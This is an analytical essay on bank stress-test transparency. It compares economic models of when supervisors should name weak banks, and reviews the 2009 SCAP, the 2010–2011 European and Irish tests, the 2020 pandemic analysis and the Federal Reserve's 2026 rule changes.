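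All of this depends on the supervisor's blind spot, its inability to recognise diversifying banks. Without it, the supervisor could publish every time without pushing banks into the same assets. Blind spots can be large. Dogra and Rhee cite research showing that the official stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage giants, failed to detect their insolvency. The test's worst case for house prices was milder than the crash that followed, and its model underestimated defaults.

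### A level of transparency between the extremes

In Jungherr's model, each bank chooses how likely its portfolio is to become public. *Running from the spotlight?*, a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics, explains that banks choose too little transparency because rivals can copy a portfolio they can see. A bank that hides its loans loses some value but hurts its competitors more, so it gains customers. Every bank does the same, and all of them end up less trustworthy. With more banks in the market, each one's secrets matter less to the others, so banks hide less.

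A regulator can improve on this by requiring more disclosure. Jungherr still advises against full transparency, because opacity protects banks from runs when their choices turn out to be unlucky. For a given set of loans, more disclosure can make runs more likely. It reduces the overall danger only because banks respond by choosing safer loans.

Moreno and Takalo also favour an intermediate level of transparency, but their reason applies even if banks can't change their risks. In their model, transparency gives each creditor a more accurate private estimate of whether the bank's assets will pay off, so fewer creditors stay with a bad bank and fewer leave a good one. The extra withdrawals from a bad bank hurt its remaining creditors more than the avoided withdrawals from a good bank help those who stay there. If the bank can sell its assets for 80 cents on the dollar, a rise in withdrawals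 from 50 to 60 percent cuts what each remaining creditor can expect by 12.5 percent of the full return, while a fall from 10 percent to zero adds less than 3 percent.

More accurate estimates therefore make staying less attractive, and creditors become quicker to leave. Near the best level of transparency, banks respond to a further increase by taking more risk, the opposite of market discipline, so that they can offer higher returns to creditors who stay. Moreno and Takalo think a regulator needs to set the level only if a bank's failure harms people other than its creditors, and in that case they want banks to be more opaque. Jungherr wants regulators to make banks more transparent because the banks in his model hide their loans to hurt rivals, which those in Moreno and Takalo's have no reason to do.

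*Procyclical Transparency*, an incomplete earlier draft by Moreno and Takalo (2011), went further and recommended transparent banks in booms and opaque ones in recessions. This isn't among the main results of their published article. In the draft, inaccurate estimates move withdrawals towards half of the depositors who are free to leave. In a recession where 80 percent would leave with exact information, moderate error might lower that to 70 percent, because some depositors are mistakenly hopeful. In a boom, the same error might raise withdrawals from 20 percent to 30 percent. Bouvard and colleagues give the opposite advice because the creditors in their model all see how bad conditions are and, without a list, run on every bank. Opacity helps in the 2011 draft only while enough depositors remain too optimistic about their own bank.

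## Can a supervisor keep a promise to reveal more when conditions worsen?

If a supervisor names banks only in a crisis, creditors who know the policy take silence as good news and a list of names as an alarm, so the supervisor is tempted to stay silent for too long. Bouvard and colleagues show that this makes a run on the whole system more likely. In their model, the problem arises simply because the supervisor wants the banks to earn as much as possible, even though it isn't protecting its own career.

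### Why silence lasts too long

Suppose that among the same 100 banks, a sound bank earns $11 million and a weak one $5 million if creditors stay. Creditors still fund only banks they think are at least 60 percent likely to be sound. The supervisor knows the share of sound banks, but creditors start with no idea of it and will rely on a press forecast. The forecast may be up to 20 percentage points too high or too low, with every error equally likely. Before it comes out, the supervisor must choose whether to publish or stay silent.

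In this example, the best promise is to publish a full list whenever the share is below about 57.5 percent. The cutoff is below 60 percent because the supervisor also stays silent about much healthier systems. A gloomy forecast is less likely to scare creditors who trust this promise. On its own, a forecast of 44 percent would mean that the true share is between 24 and 64 percent. But if the supervisor stays silent, creditors can rule out anything below 57.5 percent, so they expect a share of about 61 percent and stay.

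Suppose the true share is 56 percent. The supervisor has promised to publish a list in this case, which would preserve $616 million of earnings. If it stays silent instead, creditors will run only if the forecast comes in below 42.5 percent, which has a 16 percent chance of happening. Silence would preserve $700 million on average, so the supervisor breaks its promise.

Creditors can work this out too. They stop believing that silence rules out 56 percent and want a better forecast before they stay, which makes silence riskier for the supervisor. The two sides settle where the supervisor stays silent down to about 54.5 percent. After a forecast of 44 percent, creditors now expect a share of about 59 percent, and they run.

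Much of the harm falls on healthier banking systems, where the supervisor would say nothing under either policy. When 60 percent of banks are sound, for example, the chance of a general run rises from 6 to 14 percent because creditors can't tell this system from one where 56 percent are sound. A supervisor deciding what to do today doesn't take that added risk into account.

Bouvard and colleagues find that the problem gets worse when creditors have very little information of their own. Suppose there is no forecast, and any share of sound banks from 20 to 80 percent is equally likely. A supervisor that could bind itself would publish a list below 40 percent and stay silent above it. Silence would then mean an average of 60 percent, and creditors would stay. But without a forecast, creditors couldn't tell if the share was really 25 percent, and silence would keep them from running then too,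 so a supervisor they trusted would never publish. Creditors know this, so they take silence to mean an average of 50 percent and run. The supervisor therefore has to publish a list even when 75 percent of banks are sound, so being unable to commit leads here to too much disclosure instead of too little.

A believable total would solve the problem. Creditors treat a missing total as a bad one, which would push supervisors to publish it. Once the total is public, the supervisor gains nothing by hiding the list at 56 percent.

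### What if the total might be false?

Investors can check a bank's published figures against its accounts, but they would need data on every bank to check a total across banks. *Rollover risk and the social value of credibility* (Pereira, 2016) adapts the Bouvard model so that the supervisor can inflate the total but faces a penalty for doing so. The penalty stands for whatever officials would lose if the truth came out, such as their jobs, their agency or the public's trust in their other work. The supervisor is more credible when the penalty is larger.

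Pereira's equations fit the original version of the 100-bank example, in which a weak bank earns $1 million. Suppose that counting one weak bank as sound costs the supervisor the equivalent of $3 million. If fewer than 52 banks are sound, a lie that prevented a run would cost too much, so the supervisor publishes a full list. If between 52 and 68 are sound, it announces 68. Above 68, it tells the truth. Creditors know this policy, so when they hear "68" they understand that the real number could be anything from 52 to 68. The average is 60, which is high enough for them to stay, so the lie prevents a run.

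| Cost of counting one weak bank as sound | The supervisor publishes a full list if sound banks number | The total it announces in middling conditions |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | fewer than 58 | 62 |
| $3 million | fewer than 52 | 68 |
| $1.5 million | fewer than 40 | 80 |
| less than $1 million | any number | creditors believe no total |

As credibility falls, the supervisor lies more and creditors demand a higher total before they relax. In the last row, a supervisor with no sound banks would find it worthwhile to claim 100, so creditors ignore every total and the supervisor has to publish bank-specific results even in excellent years. The published version, *Rollover risk and stress test credibility*, reaches the same conclusion.

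The table shows the most favorable case for the supervisor. The model also allows for more suspicious creditors, who might insist on hearing 73 when the cost is $3 million. The supervisor would then have to publish a list whenever fewer than 60 banks were sound, just as it would if it could not lie.

Pereira concludes that society should want a moderately credible supervisor, with some room for helpful exaggeration. This advice is risky because the best level of credibility is just above the worst. At a cost of $1.1 million, the supervisor can prevent every run as long as 27 banks are sound, but at $0.9 million nobody believes its totals. No legislature can set an agency's reputation that precisely, so aiming too high would be wiser. Pereira's measure of social benefit also counts only bank earnings, not the harm from the lies.

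If a supervisor with little credibility can also falsify bank-specific results, it passes the same number of banks in all conditions. Pereira assumes that every share of sound banks from zero to 100 percent is equally likely. If the supervisor always passed 80 of 100 banks, an average of 60 percent of those on the list would be sound, which is just enough for creditors. When 50 banks are sound, 30 weak ones also pass. When 90 are sound, ten of them have to fail because creditors would dismiss a longer list as a lie. Pereira notes that Danièle Nouy, then the euro area's chief bank supervisor, agreed in a 2014 interview that a credible test needs some failures.

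### Europe in 2010 and Ireland in 2011

In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published a test of 91 banks, which held 65 percent of the European market by assets. According to CEBS (2010), the adverse scenario would cost the banks €566 billion over two years and lower their combined Tier 1 capital ratio from 10.3 to 9.2 percent. Tier 1 is a broader measure than common equity tier 1, and governments had provided about 1.2 points of the ratio. Seven banks fell below the 6 percent pass mark. Cayman Compass' *Seven EU banks fail stress test* lists five Spanish banks, one German and one Greek, which together needed €3.5 billion.

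None of the seven banks that failed the 2010 stress test was Irish. Eight months later, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector* (2011) required four Irish banks to raise €24 billion in capital. Allied Irish Banks alone needed €13.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Ireland says banks need 24 billion euros more capital*.

This contrast exaggerates how gentle the European test was. Pereira uses it to suggest that the test was too gentle, as do Bouvard and colleagues, but the Irish figure included €13.2 billion for losses on loans that the banks were going to sell, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2011). Without that amount, roughly €11 billion remains, still three times the 2010 shortfall for all of Europe. The Irish test also looked ahead to the end of 2013 instead of 2011, and Ireland had needed an international bailout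 between the two tests. Some of the difference therefore reflects new bad news and a longer horizon.

Bouvard and colleagues also write that all banks passed in 2010, although the official results show that seven of the 91 failed. This error barely affects their argument, because the supervisors still missed the country where the largest shortfall soon appeared. Pereira's reading has a more serious problem. It treats 2010 as a failed attempt to reassure investors with aggregate results, after which the supervisors had to publish bank-specific ones. But the 2010 release already came with figures for each bank, including its holdings of European government debt. The 2011 release added detail, in spreadsheets that investors could download and use to redo the calculations. The episode better fits Pereira's other case, in which investors doubt the bank-specific results too, and it suggests that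 seven failures were too few to convince them.

The Irish authorities tried to win back trust by giving up control over part of the test. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Executive Summary Financial Measures Programme Report* (2011) says the bank relied heavily on loss forecasts from BlackRock, an American asset manager. MNI's *New Capital Injections To Give State Majority Stake In All Top Banks* reported that the banks needed more capital than the €18 billion to €23 billion analysts had expected, but less than the €35 billion the bailout had set aside for them. The supervisor could therefore publish bad news because the money to cover it was already available. Patrick Honohan, governor of the Central Bank of Ireland, said that market scepticism forced the banks to hold more capital than they would otherwise have needed. Pereira's calculation leaves out this effect of poor credibility, which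 is another reason not to aim for a middling amount of disclosure.

### Can a rule tie the supervisor's hands?

In the Smith School of Business article, Chaigneau suggests shielding bank supervisors from politics, as governments did with central banks. Central banks used to promise low inflation and then cut interest rates when unemployment rose, so nobody believed them until they became independent. Independence would help a supervisor resist a minister who wants to postpone bad news until after an election. But the supervisor in the Bouvard model breaks its promise even without political pressure, because silence is better for the banks at the time. Supervisors would therefore also need officials who care about what creditors will believe next time.

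A legal duty to publish is a stronger restraint. The Dodd-Frank Act requires annual tests of large American banks and requires the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of the results. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory and Company-Run Stress Test Requirements for Covered Companies* (2012) put the tests into practice. Before these rules, the Federal Reserve could choose whether to publish results. Pereira notes that it published detailed results for each bank in 2009 and none in 2011.

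However, the law requires the supervisor to publish every year, whereas under the theory it should publish only in a crisis. In the earlier example of nine calm years and one crisis, publishing every year cost $230 million, never publishing cost $600 million, and publishing only in the crisis cost $50 million. A country should therefore leave the choice to its supervisor only if the supervisor is at least 67 percent likely to start publishing when the crisis comes. But if each weak bank would have earned $5 million instead of $1 million, and creditors behaved the same way, publishing every year would cost $1.15 billion and never publishing would cost $800 million. Leaving the choice to the supervisor would then cost less than the legal duty, even if the supervisor were certain to break its promise. The case for a legal duty therefore depends heavily on weak banks being worth little.

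A fixed date also keeps publication from alarming creditors, because if results come out every June, they learn nothing from the fact that the supervisor is publishing. But a fixed timetable can't adapt to events. Under the calendar that the Federal Reserve proposed last year, draft scenarios would come out by October 15, with 30 days for comment, and final scenarios by February 15, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). If a crisis broke out in March, the test would use a scenario settled the month before, as happened with the pandemic in 2020.

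A supervisor could also promise to name banks whenever a published statistic, such as the unemployment rate, passed a certain level. It could not then postpone naming them, and creditors would learn nothing new from the fact that it had started. But unemployment usually peaks well after a panic, and the rule would ignore what the supervisor had learned in private, even though gathering that information is the reason for having a supervisor run the test.

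### A formula for how bad the scenario gets

The Federal Reserve ties the severity of its scenario to unemployment. Under the scenario design policy it adopted in 2013, unemployment in the severe scenario normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if a larger rise is needed to reach 10 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) revised that policy.

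| Unemployment at the start | Rise in the scenario | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 5.5 points | 10% |
| 6% | 4 to 5 points | 10% to 11% |
| 8% | 3 to 5 points | 11% to 13% |
| 10% | 3 to 5 points | 13% to 15% |

The extra shock gets smaller as the economy gets worse. This softens the test in a downturn, which the argument about fire sales supports, but investors know the formula in advance and can allow for it. If officials instead quietly lowered the pass mark after seeing the results, that would soften the test just as much, but investors would not know by how much.

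When unemployment is high, the formula still lets officials choose a rise of between 3 and 5 percentage points. In the June 2026 test, unemployment rose by about 5.5 points and the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 points. If the ratio fell in proportion to the rise in unemployment, choosing 5 points instead of 3 would lower it by about another 0.6 points, or $73 billion across the 32 banks. This estimate is crude because house prices and financial markets also matter, but it shows how much discretion a rule can leave. The formula also controls only how hard the test is, so the Federal Reserve could follow it exactly and still publish less.

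### The Federal Reserve's rules of September 2026

Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve Board voted 6 to 1 for new stress test rules on September 30, 2026. The Brazilian news site TNOnline summarises the details in *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. The Board will invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on any material change to its models, and it has settled which models it will use in 2027. Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and each bank's larger loss will count. From 2028, the Board will base a bank's stress capital buffer on the average of its two latest results, provided the bank took part in both tests.

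Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls by 3 percentage points in one test and, as a crisis begins, by 5 points in the next. Under the old method, its buffer would rise from 3 percent to 5. Averaging the two results raises it only to 4, so a bank with $80 billion in risk-weighted assets has to hold $3.2 billion instead of $4 billion in the first year of the crisis. If the next result is also 5, the buffer reaches 5 percent a year late. When the result drops back to 3, the buffer falls only to 4, and the bank has to hold $800 million more during the recovery than it would under the old method.

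The Federal Reserve expects its changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging each year's result with the previous year's could do that by itself. The average moves each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier, so if results vary randomly around a steady level, the typical swing is half as large. This smoothing helps if the swings come from quirks in the models but does harm if they come from real changes in risk, and the calculation is the same in both cases.

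Averaging delays the capital requirement but not the disclosure. If the Federal Reserve publishes each year's result, investors can see this year's 5. Even if it published only the average, they could double it and subtract last year's 3. In the first year of a crisis, the new rule combines an informative test with a softer requirement, a combination that neither side in the dispute over stress tests usually considers. The smaller banks that take the test only every other year get no averaging, so their requirements can still jump.

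Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve Board's vice chair for supervision, argues that public scrutiny makes the test better. When the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the buffers in February, she said that waiting for comments would let it "correct any deficiencies in our supervisory models". *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in September she pointed to two new provisions that came from public comments. Banks had pressed for the changes, and trade groups representing JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and other banks had sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for a larger say, according to Bao (2026) on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

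Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the test and leave the country relying on one that lacked credibility. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead treat it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

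### Should banks know the models?

Bowman and Barr disagree mostly about what happens once banks can see how the supervisor will judge them. Before 2019, the Federal Reserve described its models only in broad terms. It then released some equations and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) went much further by opening the models to comment.

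Leitner and Williams (2020) study this choice in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A bank knows how its risky loans would do in a crisis, while the supervisor has only a model's estimate. The bank wants to make the loans whatever their quality, because others would bear part of the loss. If it makes them and fails the test, it must replace them with safe assets and pay a penalty. The illustrative figures below use a penalty of $12 million.

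| How the loans would do in a crisis | Bank's gain if it passes | Society's gain if it passes | Chance of passing | Chance with a lower pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly | $6 million | −$6 million | 30% | 45% |
| Fairly well | $7 million | $2 million | 60% | 75% |
| Well | $8 million | $8 million | 90% | 97% |

If the supervisor publishes its model, the bank knows in advance which loans will pass and makes all of them, including 30 percent of the bad ones. If all three kinds of loan are equally likely, society gains $2.2 million on average. If the model is secret, the bank avoids the bad loans because it fears the penalty. But it also avoids the middle ones, because a 60 percent chance of gaining $7 million isn't worth a 40 percent chance of losing $12 million. Society then gains $2.4 million on average.

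The supervisor can do better by keeping the model secret and lowering the pass mark. The bank then finds the middle loans worth the risk, but not the bad ones, so society gains $3.1 million. Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full publication if the supervisor can adjust the pass mark freely. They also find that a hint can help. For a bank with a strong appetite for risk, the best policy may be a hard test with a warning when the model's estimate is low.

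This result favours Barr, but it depends on the supervisor being able to fit the pass mark to the bank. Suppose that failing costs another bank only $2 million. With the lower pass mark, that bank would make the bad loans too. A mark low enough for the cautious bank is then too low for this one, and Leitner and Williams find that full publication is better than secrecy if banks differ enough. The Federal Reserve applies the same minimum ratio to 32 banks, from credit card lenders to Wall Street trading houses, so this exception may well apply in practice. Leitner and Williams's model also leaves out Bowman's main argument, since nobody in it can improve the supervisor's estimate by commenting on it.

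How banks use the models matters most in a crisis. Suppose that half of all banks are sound, and that 95 percent of the sound banks and 25 percent of the weak ones pass. A bank that passes then has a 79 percent chance of being sound. If weak banks learn to choose assets whose risks the models underestimate, and 70 percent of them pass, that chance drops to 58 percent. Creditors who want at least 60 percent confidence would then run even on the banks that passed.

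Publishing models could also make the supervisor easier to trust. In Pereira's terms, it gives the supervisor more to lose from a false result, because experts outside the Federal Reserve can look for errors and special favours, although they still can't rerun the whole test without the banks' confidential loan data. Bowman and Barr can both be right about credibility, because publication may give outsiders more reason to believe that the Federal Reserve reported its results honestly but less reason to believe that a good result means a sound bank.

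### What can the supervisor still change in an emergency?

None of the changes announced in September ties disclosure to the state of the economy. The Federal Reserve can run extra tests, and it can also make banks submit new capital plans, as it did in 2020. Its own regulations and policy statements set much of the detail about what it publishes and when, and the Board can amend them by a vote. American law normally requires public comment before a regulation changes, but an agency can skip that step when it has good cause, and a financial panic could plausibly qualify. The Dodd-Frank Act's requirement for a summary is harder to avoid, though the summary could contain very little about each bank.

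The Board froze capital buffers in February without any emergency, which shows how easily it can change the consequences of a test. The Federal Reserve still published each bank's results in June. That suggests that publishing results is now a firmer practice than using them to set capital buffers, although there was little reason to hide anything in a calm year when all 32 banks stayed above the minimum.

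Europe and Britain rely less on law and more on custom. The European Banking Authority, which took over from CEBS in 2011, normally runs a test every two years and publishes detailed figures for each bank, but it dropped the pass or fail grade in 2016, as Shapiro and Zeng note. The Bank of England also publishes figures for each bank and has kept a pass mark. In 2015 it announced that its regular scenario would become harsher as risks built up and milder once they had materialised. This is about as close as any of the three authorities has come to publicly promising to vary its test with conditions, but it covers only how hard the test is, not how much the Bank reveals. When the pandemic arrived in 2020, the European authority postponed that year's test by a year and the Bank of England cancelled its own.

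## What did supervisors publish in the crises of 2009 and 2020?

The Federal Reserve went ahead with its own test in 2020. In June it published results for each named bank under a scenario written before the pandemic. It also published results for three pandemic scenarios, two of them much harsher, but without naming any bank. In 2009, when the banks themselves were in trouble, it had published how much capital each of the largest banks lacked.

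### Nineteen banks in the spring of 2009

By early 2009, the American government had put capital into the banks, extended its guarantees of their debts and opened emergency lending programmes. Bernanke (2010), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, recalled that these steps had averted a collapse but confidence in banks was still weak. Investors expected heavy losses and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be.

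That uncertainty can frighten creditors even if the expected loss stays the same. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and creditors expect it to lose $6 billion. If the possible losses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5 billion, the chance that they will use up all the capital is 21 percent. If a believable estimate from the supervisor cuts the standard deviation to $2 billion, that chance drops to 2 percent, even though the bank's capital and expected loss haven't changed.

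The 2009 test, the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), covered the 19 American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets. They held about two-thirds of the assets of the country's banks. Supervisors estimated each bank's losses and income for 2009 and 2010, both under the consensus forecast and in a worse recession. In the worse case, the economy shrank by 3.3 percent and house prices fell by 22 percent in 2009, and unemployment averaged 8.9 percent that year and 10.3 percent in 2010. At the end of 2010, a bank had to have a tier 1 ratio of at least 6 percent and a tier 1 common ratio of at least 4 percent. Tier 1 common was an early version of common equity tier 1.

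The recession in the scenario was not extreme, since actual unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, but supervisors projected severe losses from it. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put total losses at $599 billion and the loss rate on loans at 9.1 percent over two years, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. The banks' actual loss rate was about 6.8 percent over the nine quarters from the start of 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020).

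Ten of the 19 banks fell short.

| Bank | Shortfall at the end of 2008 | Shortfall left in May 2009 | Shortfall left, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $46.5 billion | $33.9 billion | 2.1% |
| Wells Fargo | $17.3 billion | $13.7 billion | 1.3% |
| GMAC | $6.7 billion | $11.5 billion | 6.7% |
| Citigroup | $92.6 billion | $5.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Regions | $2.9 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.1% |
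| SunTrust | $3.4 billion | $2.2 billion | 1.4% |
| KeyCorp | $2.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.7% |
| Morgan Stanley | $8.3 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| Fifth Third | $2.6 billion | $1.1 billion | 1.0% |
| PNC | $2.3 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.2% |

The total fell from $185 billion to $74.6 billion before supervisors published the results, because they counted the capital that banks had raised or arranged since December and their better earnings in early 2009. Citigroup accounted for most of the drop. It had offered to exchange preferred shares for ordinary ones, which lowered its share of the total because preferred shares counted towards tier 1 capital but not tier 1 common.

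The supervisors also published each bank's losses by type of loan and the income it would have to cover them. The loss rates alone would have misled investors about American Express. It had the highest loss rate on loans of the 19 banks, at 14.3 percent, but it did not need to raise capital because its $11.9 billion of income and reserves exceeded its $11.2 billion of losses.

### The argument over publishing

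Supervisors normally keep their findings about a bank confidential. According to Bernanke, they do so because banks cooperate more willingly when findings stay private, and because investors may read too much into a few bad ones. Early in 2009, some observers warned that publishing the stress test results might backfire. Releasing a list of ten banks short of capital in the middle of a crisis could easily have caused runs on those banks.

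The supervisors published anyway because they thought greater clarity would do more to restore confidence. They prepared investors by releasing a paper on their data and methods on April 24. On May 6, the Federal Reserve (2009) and the other agencies announced that results for each bank would follow the next day. Bernanke thought the detail made the test credible because outside analysts could assess the findings themselves.

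If supervisors had published only a total, investors would have learned that ten of 19 banks needed $74.6 billion, but not which ten. An investor with no other information would have put the chance of a shortfall at 53 percent for Bank of America and also for State Street, which needed nothing. But Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found in a 2014 study that investors had largely worked out which banks would fall short before the results appeared. The new information in May was the size of each shortfall.

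This fits Bernanke's account, in which investors could not tell how large the losses would be, better than it fits Bouvard and colleagues' model, in which creditors cannot tell one bank from another. The difference affects how much to publish, because a supervisor can resolve some of the doubt about the size of losses by publishing an aggregate figure.

### The money behind the results

The supervisors gave the ten banks 30 days to write a plan and six months to carry it out. A bank that could not find private investors could ask the Treasury for capital through the Capital Assistance Program. Geithner (2009) presented the program and the test results together on the day of publication, in *Statement from Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner Regarding the Treasury Capital Assistance Program*.

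The Treasury already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks and was willing to consider exchanging them for a new kind that could convert into ordinary shares. Such an exchange could close much of the gap without new public money, because the banks had almost enough tier 1 capital and were mainly short of tier 1 common. The supervisors called for new tier 1 capital at only two banks, $9.1 billion at GMAC and $0.4 billion at Regions.

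All of the ten banks except GMAC, a car lender, raised what they needed by selling new shares or persuading holders of preferred shares to convert. GMAC took more money from the Treasury. By May 2010, the 19 banks had added more than $200 billion of common equity, although the test had required only $75 billion. The OCC (2010), another federal bank supervisor, recalled that the speed at which private capital arrived surprised policymakers, and that talk of nationalising banks had faded. Some banks had to issue shares before they could repay the government, so confidence in the test doesn't explain all of the extra capital.

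In Bouvard and colleagues' model, creditors run on every bank that a full list marks as weak. In 2009, none of the ten banks named as weak collapsed. Creditors who learned that Bank of America was $33.9 billion short also learned that it had to fill the gap by November, and that the Treasury would supply the money if nobody else did. The episode is therefore evidence for naming weak banks while standing ready to recapitalise them, but not for naming them without that support.

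Itay Goldstein, who weighed the costs and benefits of disclosure in a paper with Sapra, told Knowledge at Wharton that a supervisor that names a troubled bank should also say what it is doing about the problem. If it can't, he said, it should publish only aggregate results. But once a crisis is under way, he saw "no choice but to disclose", because silence could do more damage when confidence is already so low. He doubted that disclosure would help much even then.

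Bernanke was more positive and called publication an important reason for the test's success. But he was judging his own programme, and nobody had tried providing the same capital and guarantees while keeping the results secret. He also acknowledged that the test had missed one of its aims, because banks were still cutting lending a year later.

### Three scenarios for a pandemic

The Federal Reserve published its regular 2020 scenario, in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent, in early February. By April, actual unemployment was 14.7 percent. That month the supervisors wrote three more scenarios, based on the range of professional forecasts. In the V-shaped scenario, the economy collapses and recovers quickly. In the U-shaped one, the recovery takes much longer. In the W-shaped one, a second outbreak causes a second recession.

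The banks' balance sheets dated from the end of 2019, so the supervisors adjusted them. They assumed that lending to companies had grown by 12 percent, because many companies had drawn on their credit lines in March. They also cut the credit ratings of borrowers in hard-hit industries, such as travel and restaurants, by one letter grade.

The results for the 33 banks, before any dividends or share buybacks, were as follows.

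| Scenario | Peak unemployment | Loan losses | Lowest aggregate capital ratio | A quarter of banks would fall to this ratio or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 10.0% | $430 billion | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| V-shaped | 19.5% | $560 billion | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| U-shaped | 15.6% | $700 billion | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| W-shaped | 16.0% | $680 billion | 7.7% | 4.8% |

Investors could learn more from the last column than from an ordinary aggregate. It showed that in the W-shaped recession, about eight of the 33 banks would fall to 4.8 percent or lower, close to or below the required minimum of 4.5 percent, but it did not name those banks.

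They could make a reasonable guess from each bank's result under the February scenario, which the Federal Reserve published the same day. A bank that did badly in that scenario would probably do badly in a worse recession too. But the pandemic scenarios were especially hard on some kinds of loan. Hotel vacancies peaked at 80 percent in all three, for instance, so a bank with many loans to hotels could do much worse than its February result suggested.

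The supervisors ignored most of the government's support for households and companies, which would have reduced losses. They also ignored payouts to shareholders. Payouts in the first half of 2020 alone would have lowered the aggregate ratio by about half a percentage point. The same reduction would have taken a bank from 4.8 percent to 4.3 percent, below the minimum.

### Why the Federal Reserve named no banks

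Quarles (2020), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explained the decision in *The Adaptability of Stress Testing* a week before the results came out. He said that in a normal year supervisors publish their scenario two months before the test begins and take another two months to run it. This time they lacked the time and data for a full test, so they used rough economic paths and partly updated balance sheets. On the day of publication, he added in *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Quarles* (2020) that the analysis "was not a stress test" and that its purpose was to understand the banking system as a whole.

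Rough methods are a good reason to prefer aggregate results if the errors differ from bank to bank. Suppose supervisors typically misjudge a bank's ratio by 1.5 percentage points, which could be the difference between 5.5 percent and 4 percent. Across 33 banks of equal size, independent errors mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by about 0.26 points.

But errors that affect every bank in the same way, such as leaving out government support, don't cancel out. That omission distorted the aggregate results as much as it would have distorted bank-specific ones. Errors at individual banks also make the banks look more different from one another than they are, so the 4.8 percent figure may have made the weakest quarter look worse than it was.

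The shortage of time is a less convincing reason. In 2009, the supervisors began in February and published results for every bank on May 7. In 2020, they had about as long, writing the pandemic scenarios in early April and publishing on June 25. The 2020 data were poor partly because the supervisors chose not to bother the banks, whereas in 2009 they had gone back and forth with them to get complete and comparable data. Banking Exchange's *Fed’s Quarles says stress testing innovations helped steer banks through Covid-19 crisis* quotes Quarles's later explanation that the supervisors had worked "purely internally" to spare banks an extra burden.

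Four days before publication, Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* (2020) urged Quarles to name the banks. It argued that creditors who see only aggregate results may suspect that some banks are weak and run on all of them. It also warned that people would wonder what the supervisors were hiding, and cited 2009 as the example to follow. Three senators made a similar complaint and called transparency a "bedrock principle" of the tests in a letter quoted in Money and Banking's *Stress tests lack COVID-scale stress*.

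The open letter also predicted that secrecy would fail because the healthiest banks would publish their own results as soon as they could, and securities law might force others to follow. The Federal Reserve prevented this by not giving any bank its own result. A strong bank could still publish its own estimate, but investors would have had less reason to believe it.

No general run followed, but that is little evidence of whether aggregate results were enough, because creditors had not been close to running. In his statement, Quarles described banks as absorbing "a crush of deposits".

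The choice fits the graded rule of Bouvard and colleagues, under which a supervisor publishes only aggregate results after a moderate shock. If eight of 33 banks were weak, each bank would have a 76 percent chance of being sound, above the 60 percent that creditors need in the earlier examples. The real figure was probably higher, since those eight banks came near the minimum only in the harshest scenario. The shock can count as moderate even though the recession was very severe for workers and shops, because the rule depends on the condition of the banks.

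Money and Banking saw more danger. It cited SRISK, which uses share prices to estimate how much capital financial firms would lack after a market crash. For American firms, the total was nearly $800 billion on June 19, 2020, close to its peak in the 2007 to 2009 crisis. Low share prices raise this estimate even if investors are only worried about profits, but the figure shows that shareholders were much more nervous than depositors.

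### Payouts to shareholders

After the June results, the Federal Reserve limited what all the large banks could pay to shareholders. For the third quarter it banned share buybacks, which had made up about 70 percent of payouts in recent years. The Federal Reserve (2020) also capped each bank's dividend at the lower of its second-quarter dividend and its average quarterly income over the past year.

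Lael Brainard, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, opposed this decision because it still let banks pay out capital they might need. In *Statement by Governor Brainard* (2020), she objected that the banks had already paid out more than their past year's income, so a dividend based on that income would come out of their remaining capital. For example, a bank that earned $4 billion, $4 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion in the last four quarters would have an average quarterly income of $3 billion. It could pay a $3 billion dividend if it had paid that much in the second quarter, even though it was now earning only $1 billion.

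Brainard would have temporarily halted payouts at all large banks. She pointed out that a quarter of the banks could be close to their minimum requirements in the harsher scenarios, and that such banks tend to cut lending even to good borrowers. Her statement did not criticise the Federal Reserve for withholding the names of those banks.

Treating all banks alike also made it easier to withhold their names. If the Federal Reserve had stopped dividends only at the weakest eight banks, it would have revealed which eight they were. But equal treatment meant that strong banks had to give up buybacks they could afford. Money and Banking, though critical of secrecy, also wanted a general halt, partly because it would limit the stigma for any one bank.

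The Federal Reserve was more lenient with capital requirements. Quarles wanted to avoid tightening them in a crisis if possible, so the Board set each bank's buffer using the February scenario rather than the harsher ones. Banks still worried about the next round of tests. SIFMA, the trade group for securities firms, asked the Federal Reserve in *Unpacking the Federal Reserve’s COVID-19 Sensitivity Analysis* not to add to the strain on banks in that round.

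### The second test of 2020

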